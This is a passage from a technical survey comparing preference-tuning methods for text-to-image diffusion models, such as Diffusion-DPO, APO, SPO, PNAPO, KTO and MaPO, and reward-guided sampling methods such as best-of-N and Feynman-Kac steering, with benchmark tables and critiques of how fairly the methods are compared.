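The frozen base model, which serves as the reference, also limits how far tuning changes the generator. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), Kang, Lim and colleagues replaced the reference with the current tuned model every 32 training steps, and the generator could no longer make plausible images. They prevented this by updating the reference only until its estimated divergence from the original model reached a threshold.

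### Drift away from realistic images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain geometrically how quality declines. Almost all possible arrays of pixels look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while moving off it distorts the image. The squared errors in the DPO loss count both kinds of movement equally.

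In one experiment, a small diffusion model first learned to generate points on a circle placed in a 32-dimensional space. DPO then trained it on preference pairs with one point from each half of the circle, where the point on the right was the winner. This moved samples to the right, but many of them left the circle. Two related methods had the same problem.

Their remedy, APO, relies on the Jacobian J of the base denoiser, a matrix that describes how the predicted noise responds to small changes in the noisy image. The prediction changes quickly when the image moves off the surface and slowly when it moves along it. APO therefore replaces each squared error ‖δ‖² in the loss with

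‖δ‖² + γ ‖Jᵀδ‖²

so that errors in the sensitive directions count for more. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

For SD 1.5, J has 16,384 rows and columns, which makes it too large to compute at every step. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the extra term by nudging the noisy image in a random direction v and running the base denoiser again. The change in its output, divided by the size of the nudge, approximates Jv. The average of ((Jv)·δ)² over random directions equals ‖Jᵀδ‖², and they found that one direction per image was enough.

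On the HPSv2 prompts, APO raised SD 1.5's ImageReward to 0.69, compared with 0.34 for Diffusion-DPO. It also needed only 900 training steps to DPO's roughly 2,000, which cut computing time from 206 GPU-hours to 113. In a separate study, 40 participants compared images from base SDXL, a DPO-tuned version and an APO-tuned version. They chose APO for realism in 78% of comparisons and for aesthetic quality in 76%.

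The theory behind APO has a gap, because the extra term applies to the rejected image as well as the preferred one, with the sign reversed. For the rejected image, a larger error in the sensitive directions lowers the loss. APO therefore doesn't simply discourage moves off the surface, and the case for it rests mainly on the experiments.

One of those experiments tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) during training. FID compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower value means the two sets are more alike. Wang and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. DPO and three other preference methods raised the FID of SD 1.5 during training, DPO the most, while APO lowered it from around 20 to 16.65.

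A rising FID can reflect a change of subject or style as well as a loss of quality. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) attributes part of the rise in its tuned models to their training on DiffusionDB prompts, which describe a different kind of image from COCO's. If a model learns to favour polished digital art, its images will move away from COCO's even if the art is excellent. This weakens the evidence against DPO, although it doesn't explain why APO, trained on the same pairs, moved closer to COCO.

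### How much variety is lost

The objective itself leads to some loss of variety, because the tilted distribution favours images with high rewards. Repeated draws for a prompt should therefore resemble one another more than before tuning. This loss is a fault when the model drops images that people like just as much as the ones it keeps, as it did in the eight-cluster experiment.

Wang and colleagues measured variety among images made for the same prompt using LPIPS distance and DINO variance. LPIPS distance, averaged over pairs of images, estimates how different two images look. DINO variance measures the spread of features from DINO, a network that responds more to what an image contains. Images from the DPO-tuned model grew more alike during training. Both measures stayed higher with APO throughout, and the gap widened. They describe the direction of these curves but give no values, so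 it is hard to say whether a user would notice the loss of variety.

More detailed figures come from models tuned by reinforcement learning, a different training method. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested versions of FLUX.1-dev trained to maximise HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. They wrote 3,200 prompts that name a particular kind of face, artistic style, layout or lighting, and scored how well each model's images covered the range.

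| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of lighting and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward most and lost the most variety. Flow-GRPO covered a quarter as much of the style range as the base model. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse and attribute it to biases in the reward model, such as a bias towards smooth, glossy pictures. Their method, D²-Align, first learns a correction to the reward and then trains on the corrected version. It scored better than the base model on all four measures, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety.

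These figures can't replace measurements of DPO, which learns from people's choices rather than a reward model's scores. The tests also differ. Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could still produce a particular style on request. A DPO-tuned model might do this well but still produce nearly the same picture each time from a vaguer prompt.

### What a viewer can see

The Stable Diffusion 3 paper describes DPO-tuned samples as generally more attractive, with better-spelled text. Too much training makes the images worse. In the SD 1.5 runs of Fu and colleagues, colours became oversaturated, textures acquired artefacts and shapes became distorted. Very high CFG also oversaturates images. This is consistent with the suspicion that models tuned on Pick-a-Pic partly learn to imitate stronger guidance, but doesn't confirm it.

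There is less evidence on composition. Hu, Zhang and Kuang (2025), in *D-Fusion*, tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to follow prompts such as a named animal driving a car. The training pairs were the model's own images, ranked by CLIPScore. On new prompts of the same type, ordinary DPO raised CLIPScore only from 0.3725 to 0.3733.

They suspected that the images in each pair differed in too many irrelevant ways. A winner might show the right animal but also have a different background, and the loss doesn't isolate the difference that mattered. So they made a new winner for each loser by regenerating the image from the loser's initial noise while copying internal features from a better image, but only in the areas the prompt described. The two images then shared most of their background. Training on these pairs raised CLIPScore to 0.3758, a gain about four times as large. The gain is still small,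 and CLIPScore served as both the training signal and the test, but what tuning changes in an image seems to depend heavily on what differs within the pairs.

Few papers directly measure colour, detail and composition in base and tuned images made from the same starting noise. Most show a few selected examples and otherwise rely on preference scores.

### Timesteps, weights and attention maps

Whether tuning mainly affects layout or detail depends on the noise levels at which it acts. Kang and colleagues divided the timesteps into ten intervals and measured the average size of the implicit reward in each, using 500 Pick-a-Pic pairs. It was smallest at the noisiest steps, where generation begins. They concluded that DPO has trouble learning preferences there, so they trained on those steps more often and gave them more weight. Combined with the moving reference, this raised the average win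 rate over SD 1.5 from 69% to 79% on Pick-a-Pic prompts. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the timestep changes alone. They also measured the reward on a model trained with the moving reference, so the pattern across timesteps may differ for plain Diffusion-DPO.

A small implicit reward can accompany a large change to the picture. The reward is a difference in squared noise errors, but when the sampler estimates the finished image, it multiplies any change in the predicted noise by √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ). That factor is about 10 when aₜ = 0.01, near the noisy end, and about 0.1 when aₜ = 0.99, so the same change in the predicted noise moves the estimated image about 100 times as far at the noisy end.

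Wang and colleagues found that the middle timesteps mattered most for their method, which uses APO above a chosen timestep and ordinary DPO below it. Scores dropped most when they raised the threshold from 400 to 600 out of 1,000, so that DPO replaced APO on the steps in between. This shows where APO improves on DPO, but it is only indirect evidence of where DPO changes the model.

Preference tuning spreads the training signal evenly across the image, so a change in background texture can count as much as the difference between a legible and an illegible number (*ToPO*, 2026). *ToPO* instead gives more weight to the regions that the base model's attention maps connect to important words in the prompt.

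Few papers report how far the weights move, but the training settings put a rough limit on it. AdamW, the optimiser that Jiang and colleagues used for SD 1.5, moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. Their 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ can therefore change a weight by no more than about 0.002, and probably by much less, because successive steps partly cancel. At the learning rate that Wallace and colleagues used, the limit for the same number of steps would be about 0.04.

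Preference tuning can improve a model's images with only a low-rank change to its weights. The Stable Diffusion 3 team froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which add the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix. People preferred the images made with rank-128 adapters. This doesn't show that full tuning also makes a low-rank change.

Jiang and colleagues took the difference in weights between a lightly tuned SDXL and the base model, multiplied it by a constant, and added it back to the base weights. The resulting model beat base SDXL in 77% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over six scores, against 66% for the released Diffusion-DPO model. They intended the scaling to approximate, with less computation, a sampling method that amplifies the difference between the two models' predictions, but that method averaged only 69%. Much of the learned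 preference is evidently encoded in the direction of the weight change, although the approximation wrongly assumes that the network's predictions change linearly along that direction.

Little is known about how preference tuning changes a diffusion model's internal representations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes studies that compare language models before and after preference tuning, and sort their internal features into those that tuning strengthened, weakened or redirected. Few such studies have been published on preference-tuned image generators. Hu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's cross-attention maps, which link each word of the prompt to regions of the image, to build training pairs, but did not compare the maps before and after tuning. Such a comparison would need no new training for SD 1.5 or SDXL, because both the base and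 the DPO-tuned weights are public.

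## Successors to Diffusion-DPO in controlled comparisons

Most successors to Diffusion-DPO keep its sigmoid loss and change another part of the method, such as which images form a pair, where their noisy versions come from, or which model serves as the reference. The gradient safeguard of Fu and colleagues and the geometry-aware loss APO are two examples. Nearly every paper reports an improvement over Diffusion-DPO, but its size depends heavily on the baseline.

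Some researchers compare their method with the weights Wallace and colleagues released. Others retrain Diffusion-DPO themselves, often with much less computation. Li, Li and colleagues did both for SDXL. Most recent papers multiply PickScore and HPSv2 by 100. On that scale, base SDXL scored 22.3 on PickScore, the released Diffusion-DPO model 22.7, and the retrained version only 22.45. So when a method beats a retrained baseline, that baseline may have been undertrained.

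### Judging each denoising step

Diffusion-DPO applies one judgement about two finished images to every noise level. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can mislead training. For a prompt about a cat jumping on a dog, the preferred image had the better layout, but the cat's leg merged into the dog's body, while the rejected image had cleaner details. Diffusion-DPO would favour the merged leg even at the low noise levels where details form.

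Their method, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), makes a new comparison at each step:

1. From the current noisy image xₜ, the sampler draws four candidates for xₜ₋₁, which differ only in their fresh noise.
2. A scoring network rates the candidates. The best becomes the winner and the worst becomes the loser.
3. The sampler picks one of the four at random and continues from there.

The loss for each pair is the same as D3PO's, except that the winner and loser come from the same xₜ. The normaliser therefore cancels at every step, which fixes the gap in D3PO's derivation. The candidates also have nearly the same layout, so the comparison is mostly about details.

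SPO's scoring network has to score partly denoised images. Liang and colleagues started from PickScore, added the timestep as an input, and trained it on Pick-a-Pic pairs with the same noise added to both images. This assumes that noise doesn't change which image is better, which is implausible when hardly any of the image remains. SPO therefore makes no comparisons above timestep 750 of 1,000. Tuning SD 1.5 with those steps included lowered its ImageReward from −0.16 to −0.45. Tuning it with the ordinary PickScore as the scoring network also lowered ImageReward, to −0.30.

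On SDXL, one step changed the image too little to give a clear winner, so each candidate ran for four steps before the comparison. The table shows the SDXL results, and its first four columns use 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| SDXL | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.95 | 26.95 | 0.54 | 5.95 | 0.534 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 29.31 | 0.94 | 6.02 | 0.596 |
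| SPO | 23.06 | 31.80 | 1.08 | 6.36 | 0.552 |

SPO leads on all four learned scores but gains less than a third as much as Diffusion-DPO on GenEval. The gap is widest on matching attributes to the right objects, where Diffusion-DPO raised the success rate from 18% to 30% and SPO only to 20%. This fits the way SPO forms pairs, since the model can't learn much about which objects to draw or where to put them from candidates that share a layout.

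Liang and colleagues also asked ten people to compare images for 300 prompts. SPO beat Diffusion-DPO in 58% of comparisons on visual appeal and 53% on overall preference. The PickScore result is weak evidence, since SPO's judge began as PickScore, but the aesthetic predictor was not used in training.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to the settings used. On SD 1.5, SPO scored only 0.06 higher than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward. Drawing two, four or eight candidates per step gave ImageReward values of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.42, so changing the number of candidates shifted the score by more than the gap between the methods.

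Training SDXL with SPO took about 234 GPU-hours, including the judge, compared with 4,800 for Diffusion-DPO. Part of the difference may come from SPO training only low-rank adapters. SPO needs sampling steps with some randomness, and Liang and colleagues list SD3 and FLUX as models it can't be used on, because flow-matching models normally sample deterministically.

### Recovering the real path

Diffusion-DPO makes its noisy images by adding fresh noise to finished ones, but the tuned model would probably have reached the finished images by other denoising paths. Two methods try to recover the real path, one by calculating it and the other by storing the starting noise.

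Inversion-DPO, from Li, Li and colleagues, runs a deterministic sampler backwards from the finished image. The calculation assumes that the predicted noise barely changes between neighbouring steps, which is more accurate when the steps are small. If the path belongs to the tuned model, that model predicts it without error, and two of the four terms in the Diffusion-DPO loss disappear:

−log σ( β · sum over t of [ ‖ε̂_θ(xₜʷ) − ε̂_ref(xₜʷ)‖² − ‖ε̂_θ(xₜˡ) − ε̂_ref(xₜˡ)‖² ] )

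As written, this loss gives training no initial direction, since the tuned and base models start out identical and both distances and their gradients are therefore zero. The paper's diagram shows a different method, in which the paths come from the base model and the tuned model learns to match the noise along the winner's path and depart from the noise along the loser's. It is unclear which version produced the results.

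On SDXL, Inversion-DPO reached a PickScore of 23.2, against 22.7 for the released Diffusion-DPO model, and an aesthetic score of 6.24 against 6.05. On SD 1.5, the two methods tied on PickScore at 21.2 and differed by 0.01 on the aesthetic score. The claim that training converges more than twice as fast is based on the retrained baseline, which needed 2,000 steps to reach a PickScore that Inversion-DPO reached in 1,000. That comparison is in training steps, so it excludes the compute needed to invert each image, which takes another 20 to 80 passes through the denoiser.

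Hu, Zhang and Kuang tried the same kind of inversion on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that it did not noticeably improve how well images matched their prompts. They attribute this to the assumption about neighbouring steps. However, their sampler used only 20 steps. Li, Li and colleagues got their best results with 80 steps, and their PickScore fell to 22.8 with 20. The step count could therefore explain some of the disagreement, although the two teams also used different models, data and tests.

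Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, avoid inversion by saving the noise each image started from. Their method, PNAPO, applies to rectified flow, the straight-line kind of flow matching used in SD3 and FLUX. It estimates each intermediate state by mixing the finished image with its starting noise, whereas Flow-DPO draws new noise every time. The loss is otherwise the same as Flow-DPO's with a constant β.

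The estimate is approximate because real sampling paths still curve somewhat, as the network predicts an average direction over many possible images. Existing datasets such as Pick-a-Pic don't include the starting noise, so Lu and colleagues generated two new images for each of 20,000 DiffusionDB prompts and labelled the pairs with HPSv2.1.

PNAPO also varies β, multiplying it by two factors. The first is 2σ(δ) − 1, where δ is the difference between the winner's and loser's HPSv2.1 scores. This factor is zero for a tie, 0.46 for a gap of one point and 0.91 for a gap of three, so pairs with nearly equal scores have almost no effect. The second factor falls from 1 to ½ between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which lets the model move further from its base later in training.

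Lu and colleagues retrained Diffusion-DPO with the same settings and tested each change separately on FLUX.1-dev. The table gives median scores on 3,200 prompts from HPD v2.

| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.50 | 22.95 | 1.175 | 6.299 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 30.84 | 22.97 | 1.185 | 6.307 |
| With stored noise | 31.08 | 23.06 | 1.201 | 6.394 |
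| With varying β | 30.96 | 23.00 | 1.197 | 6.368 |
| With both (PNAPO) | 31.71 | 23.19 | 1.217 | 6.475 |

On HPSv2.1, stored noise adds 0.24 to Diffusion-DPO's score and the varying β adds 0.12, but together they add 0.87. The two changes may reinforce each other, though there is no obvious reason for such a strong interaction, and the table has no error bars. GenEval rose from 0.65 to 0.66 with Diffusion-DPO and to 0.69 with PNAPO. On SD3 Medium, it rose from 0.68 to 0.69 with Diffusion-DPO and to 0.73 with PNAPO.

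When trained on pairs labelled by PickScore, PNAPO still scored 31.49 on HPSv2.1, higher than the Diffusion-DPO baseline, which was apparently trained on HPSv2.1 labels. This makes reward exploitation a less likely explanation for PNAPO's results in the main comparison, where HPSv2.1 both labelled the pairs and scored the results.

In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, plain DPO on FLUX.1-dev collapsed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and barely changed the model at 10⁻⁷. Lu and colleagues ran their DPO baseline at 10⁻⁶, a rate missing from those experiments, and found it stable but with little gain.

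The reported training time on FLUX is 35 GPU-hours for PNAPO and 422 for Diffusion-DPO. One training step needs the same denoiser passes in both methods, so the saving must come mainly from taking fewer steps. Its size is therefore sensitive to when the researchers decided that each run had finished. The user study is too small to establish much. Ten people judged 20 pairs each, and PNAPO won 72% on visual appeal but 56% overall. With 200 judgements the margin of error is about seven points, so the overall result is compatible with an even split.

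### Other kinds of preference data

Pairs are expensive to collect, while many websites already record likes and dislikes of single images. Diffusion-KTO, from *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, learns from such ratings. It maximises

σ( ±(β log(p_θ / p_ref) − Q) )

with a plus sign for liked images and a minus sign for disliked ones. Q is a running estimate of how far the tuned model has already moved from the base. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so an image that the model rates very differently from its label has little effect. In DPO, a badly misranked pair gets nearly the maximum weight, even if its label is wrong.

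The test used Pick-a-Pic v2, counting an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison. SD 1.5 tuned with Diffusion-KTO beat the released Diffusion-DPO model in 78% of comparisons on ImageReward, 74% on the aesthetic score, 62% on PickScore and 52% on HPSv2. Human judges preferred it 69% of the time. Training drew liked images 80% of the time, so part of this lead could come simply from emphasising good images. The evidence for that is mixed. Against SD 1.5 fine-tuned only on the winners, Diffusion-KTO's win rates were lower on ImageReward (65%) and the aesthetic score (56%), but higher on PickScore (73%) and HPSv2 (55%), and human judges preferred it 72% of the time.

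Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, remove the base model from the loss. They argue that it gets in the way when the preferred images look very different from what the model usually draws. DPO only asks the winner to gain probability relative to the loser. If the base model strongly favours the loser's style, the tuned model can satisfy this and still prefer that style. Their method, MaPO, minimises

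Lʷ − β log σ( T · (φʷ − φˡ) ), with φ = L / (exp(L) − 1)

where L is the denoising error on an image. The first term is ordinary training on the winner. The second rewards a gap between winner and loser, and φ flattens out as the error grows, which limits how hard training pushes the loser away.

Hong and colleagues made 1,000 pairs with SDXL in which the winner was a cartoon and the loser a realistic image. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compared the results on 100 new prompts and chose MaPO over Diffusion-DPO more than 73% of the time. In a similar test with pixel art, it chose MaPO almost every time. Hong and colleagues tested the baseline more fairly than most papers do, trying values of β from 50 to 2,500, but Diffusion-DPO did not learn the cartoon style at any of them.

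MaPO has no clear advantage over Diffusion-DPO for general preferences. When Hong and colleagues trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2, MaPO scored 31.2 on HPSv2.1 and Diffusion-DPO scored 31.1, while Diffusion-DPO led on PickScore by 22.7 to 22.5. Liang and colleagues tested published checkpoints and found Diffusion-DPO ahead on HPSv2 by 29.3 to 28.2. MaPO had better aesthetic scores in both papers. It also drops the base model from training, which reduced training time by 14.5% and peak memory by 17.5%.

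D-Fusion keeps the DPO loss but changes the training pairs so that the winning and losing images share most of their background. On prompts about what an animal is doing, its gain was roughly four times that of ordinary DPO. Hu, Zhang and Kuang found a similar advantage on two other kinds of prompt, with the same base model and amount of training data. For the colour and material of an object, ordinary DPO raised CLIPScore by 0.0011 and DPO with D-Fusion raised it by 0.0050. For the relative position of two objects, the gains were 0.0017 and 0.0063. In a separate test, 22 human raters also judged that the D-Fusion images matched the prompts better.

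### Changing the penalty or the preference model

Sun and colleagues tested several replacements for the KL penalty on top of SPO, so their results don't show how the replacements would work with plain Diffusion-DPO. On 400 prompts, SPO scored 21.62 on PickScore and 0.619 on ImageReward with the usual KL penalty, and 21.64 and 0.631 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These differences are well within the sampling error of about 0.06 and 0.05. The aesthetic score rose from 5.81 to 5.88, which is harder to dismiss as sampling error. The average CLIP similarity between images, where a higher value means less variety, was 0.845 under both penalties, compared with 0.805 for untuned SD 1.5.

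The choice of divergence changes how hard a DPO step pushes on the winner relative to the loser. Under KL, the step pushes both log-probabilities equally hard. Under Jensen–Shannon, the push on each is proportional to 1 / (1 + u), where u is the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. If the winner's probability has doubled and the loser's has halved, the loser gets twice the push that the winner does. The safeguard described earlier has the opposite effect, because it weakens the loser's gradient.

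Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, question the Bradley–Terry model because it gives each image a single reward and so can't represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Hu and colleagues instead treat tuning as a game between two generators, in which a generator wins when people prefer its images to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither generator can do better by changing only its own strategy.

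Their method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization, approaches this equilibrium in rounds. Let p_s be the model after round s. The target for the next round is

p_s₊₁(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c)^γ · p_s(x|c)^(1−γ) · exp( P(x beats p_s) / η )

where P(x beats p_s) is the chance that people prefer x to a typical image from the current model, η controls the size of each update, and γ sets how much the target depends on the original base model. The target can't be computed directly, so training uses a sigmoid loss on pairs:

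−log σ( β · [ Δ_θ − γ Δ_ref − (1 − γ) Δ_prev ] )

Each Δ is a model's log-probability for the winner minus that for the loser, and the subscript prev refers to the model from the previous round. With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO on newly generated images.

In each round, the current model generates eight images per prompt, using only ten denoising steps to save time. Five scorers (PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward) rank the images. The image with the best average rank becomes the winner, and the one with the worst becomes the loser.

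The Nash method differs from online DPO only in γ, so comparing them isolates the effect of γ. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the average win rate over base SDXL rose from 74.2% with online DPO to 77.7% with the Nash method, and on SD 1.5 it rose from 74.8% to 78.5%. Most of the SDXL gain came from ImageReward and the aesthetic score, while CLIP fell very slightly. The best setting on SD 1.5 was γ = ½, which gave an ImageReward of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for γ = 1.

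These results provide little evidence about circular preferences, because average rank puts all eight images in a single order, which removes any cycle before training begins. The same five scorers also judged the final models, so there is no held-out measure.

A weaker penalty could explain the improvement. Suppose training settles down, so that the current and previous models are nearly the same. Then Δ_prev equals Δ_θ, and the loss reduces to

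−log σ( γβ · (Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

This is DPO with γβ in place of β. Setting γ to ½ therefore has the same long-run effect as halving β, which lets the model move further from the base model. The ablation varies only γ, so it can't separate the benefit of playing against the previous model from the benefit of a looser constraint.

### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs, while online training generates new images as the model changes. Online data should be more relevant, because the model gets feedback on its current mistakes. Liang and colleagues compared the two on SD 1.5. The online methods, DDPO and D3PO, used PickScore to judge their new images, and the offline model was the released version of Diffusion-DPO.

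| SD 1.5 | Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 | 5.37 |
| Diffusion-DPO | offline | 20.98 | 25.05 | 0.11 | 5.51 |
| D3PO | online | 20.76 | 23.97 | −0.12 | 5.53 |
| DDPO | online | 21.06 | 24.91 | 0.08 | 5.59 |
| SPO | online | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.89 |

DDPO and Diffusion-DPO perform about equally well, though DDPO leads slightly on PickScore, the score it was optimising. D3PO is behind on most measures. On SDXL, Li, Li and colleagues report a PickScore of 22.7 for Diffusion-DPO, compared with 22.2 for DDPO and 22.3 for D3PO, neither of which improves on the base model. Training on newly generated images evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage. SPO does better than the other online methods, but it also labels each step separately, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training online.

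Hu, Bai and colleagues found that online training needs bad examples as well as good ones. When they fine-tuned SDXL only on the best image from each batch, it beat the base model in 43% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts. They suggest that even the best of eight images is often poor when the images are made in ten steps. The model trained with online DPO on images made the same way won 74% of comparisons. A model trained with this method can learn which of two flawed images is better without imitating the flaws they share.

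Flow-GRPO is a more recent online method for flow-matching models. It generates a group of images for one prompt, scores them with a reward model, and compares each score with the group average. Training makes the denoising steps behind above-average images more probable and the others less so. This requires a probability for each step, so Flow-GRPO replaces the deterministic sampler with a random one that produces the same distribution of images. It also uses the size of each reward, whereas ordinary DPO uses only which image was preferred.

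According to Lu and colleagues, GRPO-type methods can achieve strong results but need a lot of new sampling and careful tuning. The near-tie between Diffusion-DPO and DDPO doesn't necessarily extend to Flow-GRPO, a different algorithm for stronger models. A fair test of DPO against Flow-GRPO would start both from the same FLUX or SD3 weights, label the DPO pairs with Flow-GRPO's reward model, and give both the same number of GPU-hours, including the time spent generating images. It would also measure variety, since Flow-GRPO lost the most in Chen and colleagues' FLUX experiments.

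### What equal tuning would leave

The comparisons differ in where their baselines came from and whether the same scorer served in both training and testing.

| Method | Base models | Baseline | Scorers used in both training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | SD 1.5, SDXL | Released Diffusion-DPO | PickScore, as the judge's starting point |
| Inversion-DPO | SD 1.5, SDXL | Released and retrained Diffusion-DPO | None |
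| PNAPO | SD3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev | Retrained Diffusion-DPO | HPSv2.1 |
| Diffusion-KTO | SD 1.5 | Released Diffusion-DPO | None |
| MaPO | SDXL | Retrained Diffusion-DPO | None |
| D-Fusion | SD 2.1 | Retrained DPO | CLIPScore |
| Jensen–Shannon penalty | SD 1.5 | SPO with KL | PickScore, through SPO's judge |
| Nash method | SD 1.5, SDXL | Retrained online DPO | All five |

Even where the last column says "None", PickScore isn't fully independent, because its training data overlap with the pairs used for tuning.

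The original Diffusion-DPO loss can produce a better model than the released one. Jiang and colleagues tuned lightly with that loss, then scaled up the change in weights, and got a clearly higher win rate over base SDXL than the released model does. Differences in training settings and scaling could therefore account for many of the leads that newer methods report over the released weights.

Retraining with identical settings doesn't make a comparison entirely fair, because the settings may suit the new method better. PNAPO multiplies β by factors no greater than one, so it trains with a smaller effective β than its baseline. Training the baseline with a smaller constant β might recover some of PNAPO's gain, and the same might be true for the Nash method. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of trial runs to choose its own β, learning rate and stopping point, and then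 test the chosen models on new prompts.

MaPO learned a new style better than Diffusion-DPO even when Diffusion-DPO was run with four values of β. This is a partial test of whether tuning the baseline would remove MaPO's advantage. SPO's aesthetic gain would probably survive such tuning too. SPO raised SDXL's aesthetic score by 0.41, whereas offline Diffusion-DPO changed it by less than 0.1 in three sets of experiments (Li, Li and colleagues; Hong and colleagues; Liang and colleagues). Only Hong and colleagues retrained the baseline, so these aren't three independent results, but they give little reason to expect more tuning to close the gap. D-Fusion's gain is tiny in absolute terms, but it is also likely to last because it comes from better pairs.

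The gains of Inversion-DPO and the Nash method are less certain. Inversion-DPO's lead over the released SDXL model is half a point of PickScore and disappears on SD 1.5, while the Nash method's lead could come from a looser penalty. PNAPO falls in between because its margins over Diffusion-DPO are small but appear on two current architectures and on GenEval, which was not used in its training.

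## How images are steered towards a reward during sampling

Singhal and colleagues define the goal of steering as sampling from the tilted distribution p(x|c) · exp(λ r(c, x)), where p is the unchanged model and λ sets the strength of the steering. The KL-penalised objective used in preference tuning has the same optimum, with 1/β in place of λ. Singhal and colleagues usually set λ = 10, which corresponds to β = 0.1 and tilts the distribution strongly towards high rewards.

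The least invasive steering methods only choose among finished or half-finished images that the model has generated. More invasive methods use the reward's gradient to change the image as it forms, and can produce images that the model would never have generated without steering.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N scores only finished images. The score needn't be differentiable, so it could come from an object detector or a person choosing by eye. On an A100 GPU, SD 1.5 took 2.4 seconds to make one image and 7.3 seconds to make four.

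Drawing more images brings quickly diminishing returns. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of four images is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, the best of ten 1.5, and the best of a hundred 2.5. In *Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, Yeh, Lee and Chen (2025) put the practical ceiling for SD 1.4 at about 6.5 on the aesthetic predictor, after 800 scored images and more than ten minutes.

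Best-of-N returns only images the model made unaided, so it can't leave the model's range, but it can still shift the results a long way within that range. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, selected ImageNet pictures by a classifier's confidence. Searching harder made individual images more convincing but made the set cover less of the variety of real photographs, an effect they call verifier hacking.

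Papers usually measure a search's compute in denoiser calls, which leaves out the reward model, and this omission matters for fast generators. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) used SANA-Sprint, which makes an image in a single denoiser call, and scored its images with a vision-language model. Making and scoring six candidates took 1,662 milliseconds. They then cut this to 767 milliseconds by training a scorer that reads features from a middle layer of the generator, so that the remaining layers and the image decoder needn't run for every candidate.

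### Searching over the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the finished image, so choosing an image means choosing its starting noise. Best-of-N draws each starting noise independently. Ma, Tong and colleagues compared it with two methods that use earlier scores to decide which noises to try next.

Zero-order search works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise as the pivot.
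2. Make N new noises at a fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Denoise each one to a finished image and score it.
4. Make the best noise the new pivot and return to step 2.

This climbs towards higher rewards without computing a gradient. Search over paths works on half-finished images instead:

1. Denoise N starting noises part of the way.
2. Make M copies of each and add different fresh noise to every copy, which moves it back to a higher noise level.
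3. Denoise the copies past the point where they were before step 2, predict the clean image from each, and keep the N with the highest scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, then keep the best image.

They tested all three on FLUX.1-dev with a search budget of 2,880 denoiser calls per prompt, enough for 96 finished images at 30 calls each. With ImageReward as the target, best-of-N raised the average score from 0.97 to 1.58, zero-order search to 1.50 and search over paths to 1.49. The best-of-N images also received the highest ratings from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model that was not used in the search. The two local methods search only near their first few noises, which limits what they can find, but they preserved more variety in the ImageNet tests.

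### Feynman-Kac steering

Best-of-N finishes every image, including those that have already gone wrong halfway. Feynman-Kac steering drops such images early and spends the computation on better ones. The name comes from a family of formulas for reweighting random paths. Singhal and colleagues run it like this:

1. Start k samples from different noises.
2. Denoise all of them to the next checkpoint. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come every 20 steps.
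3. Predict the clean image x̂₀ for each sample and score it.
4. Turn the scores into weights, called potentials.
5. Draw k samples from the current ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This copies good samples and drops poor ones.
6. Return to step 2 until the images are finished, then output the one with the highest score.

Any potentials are valid if their product over a sample's whole run equals exp(λ r(c, x₀)). The samples then converge to the tilted distribution as the number of samples, k, grows. With four samples the approximation is rough, and keeping only the best image departs further from the tilted distribution.

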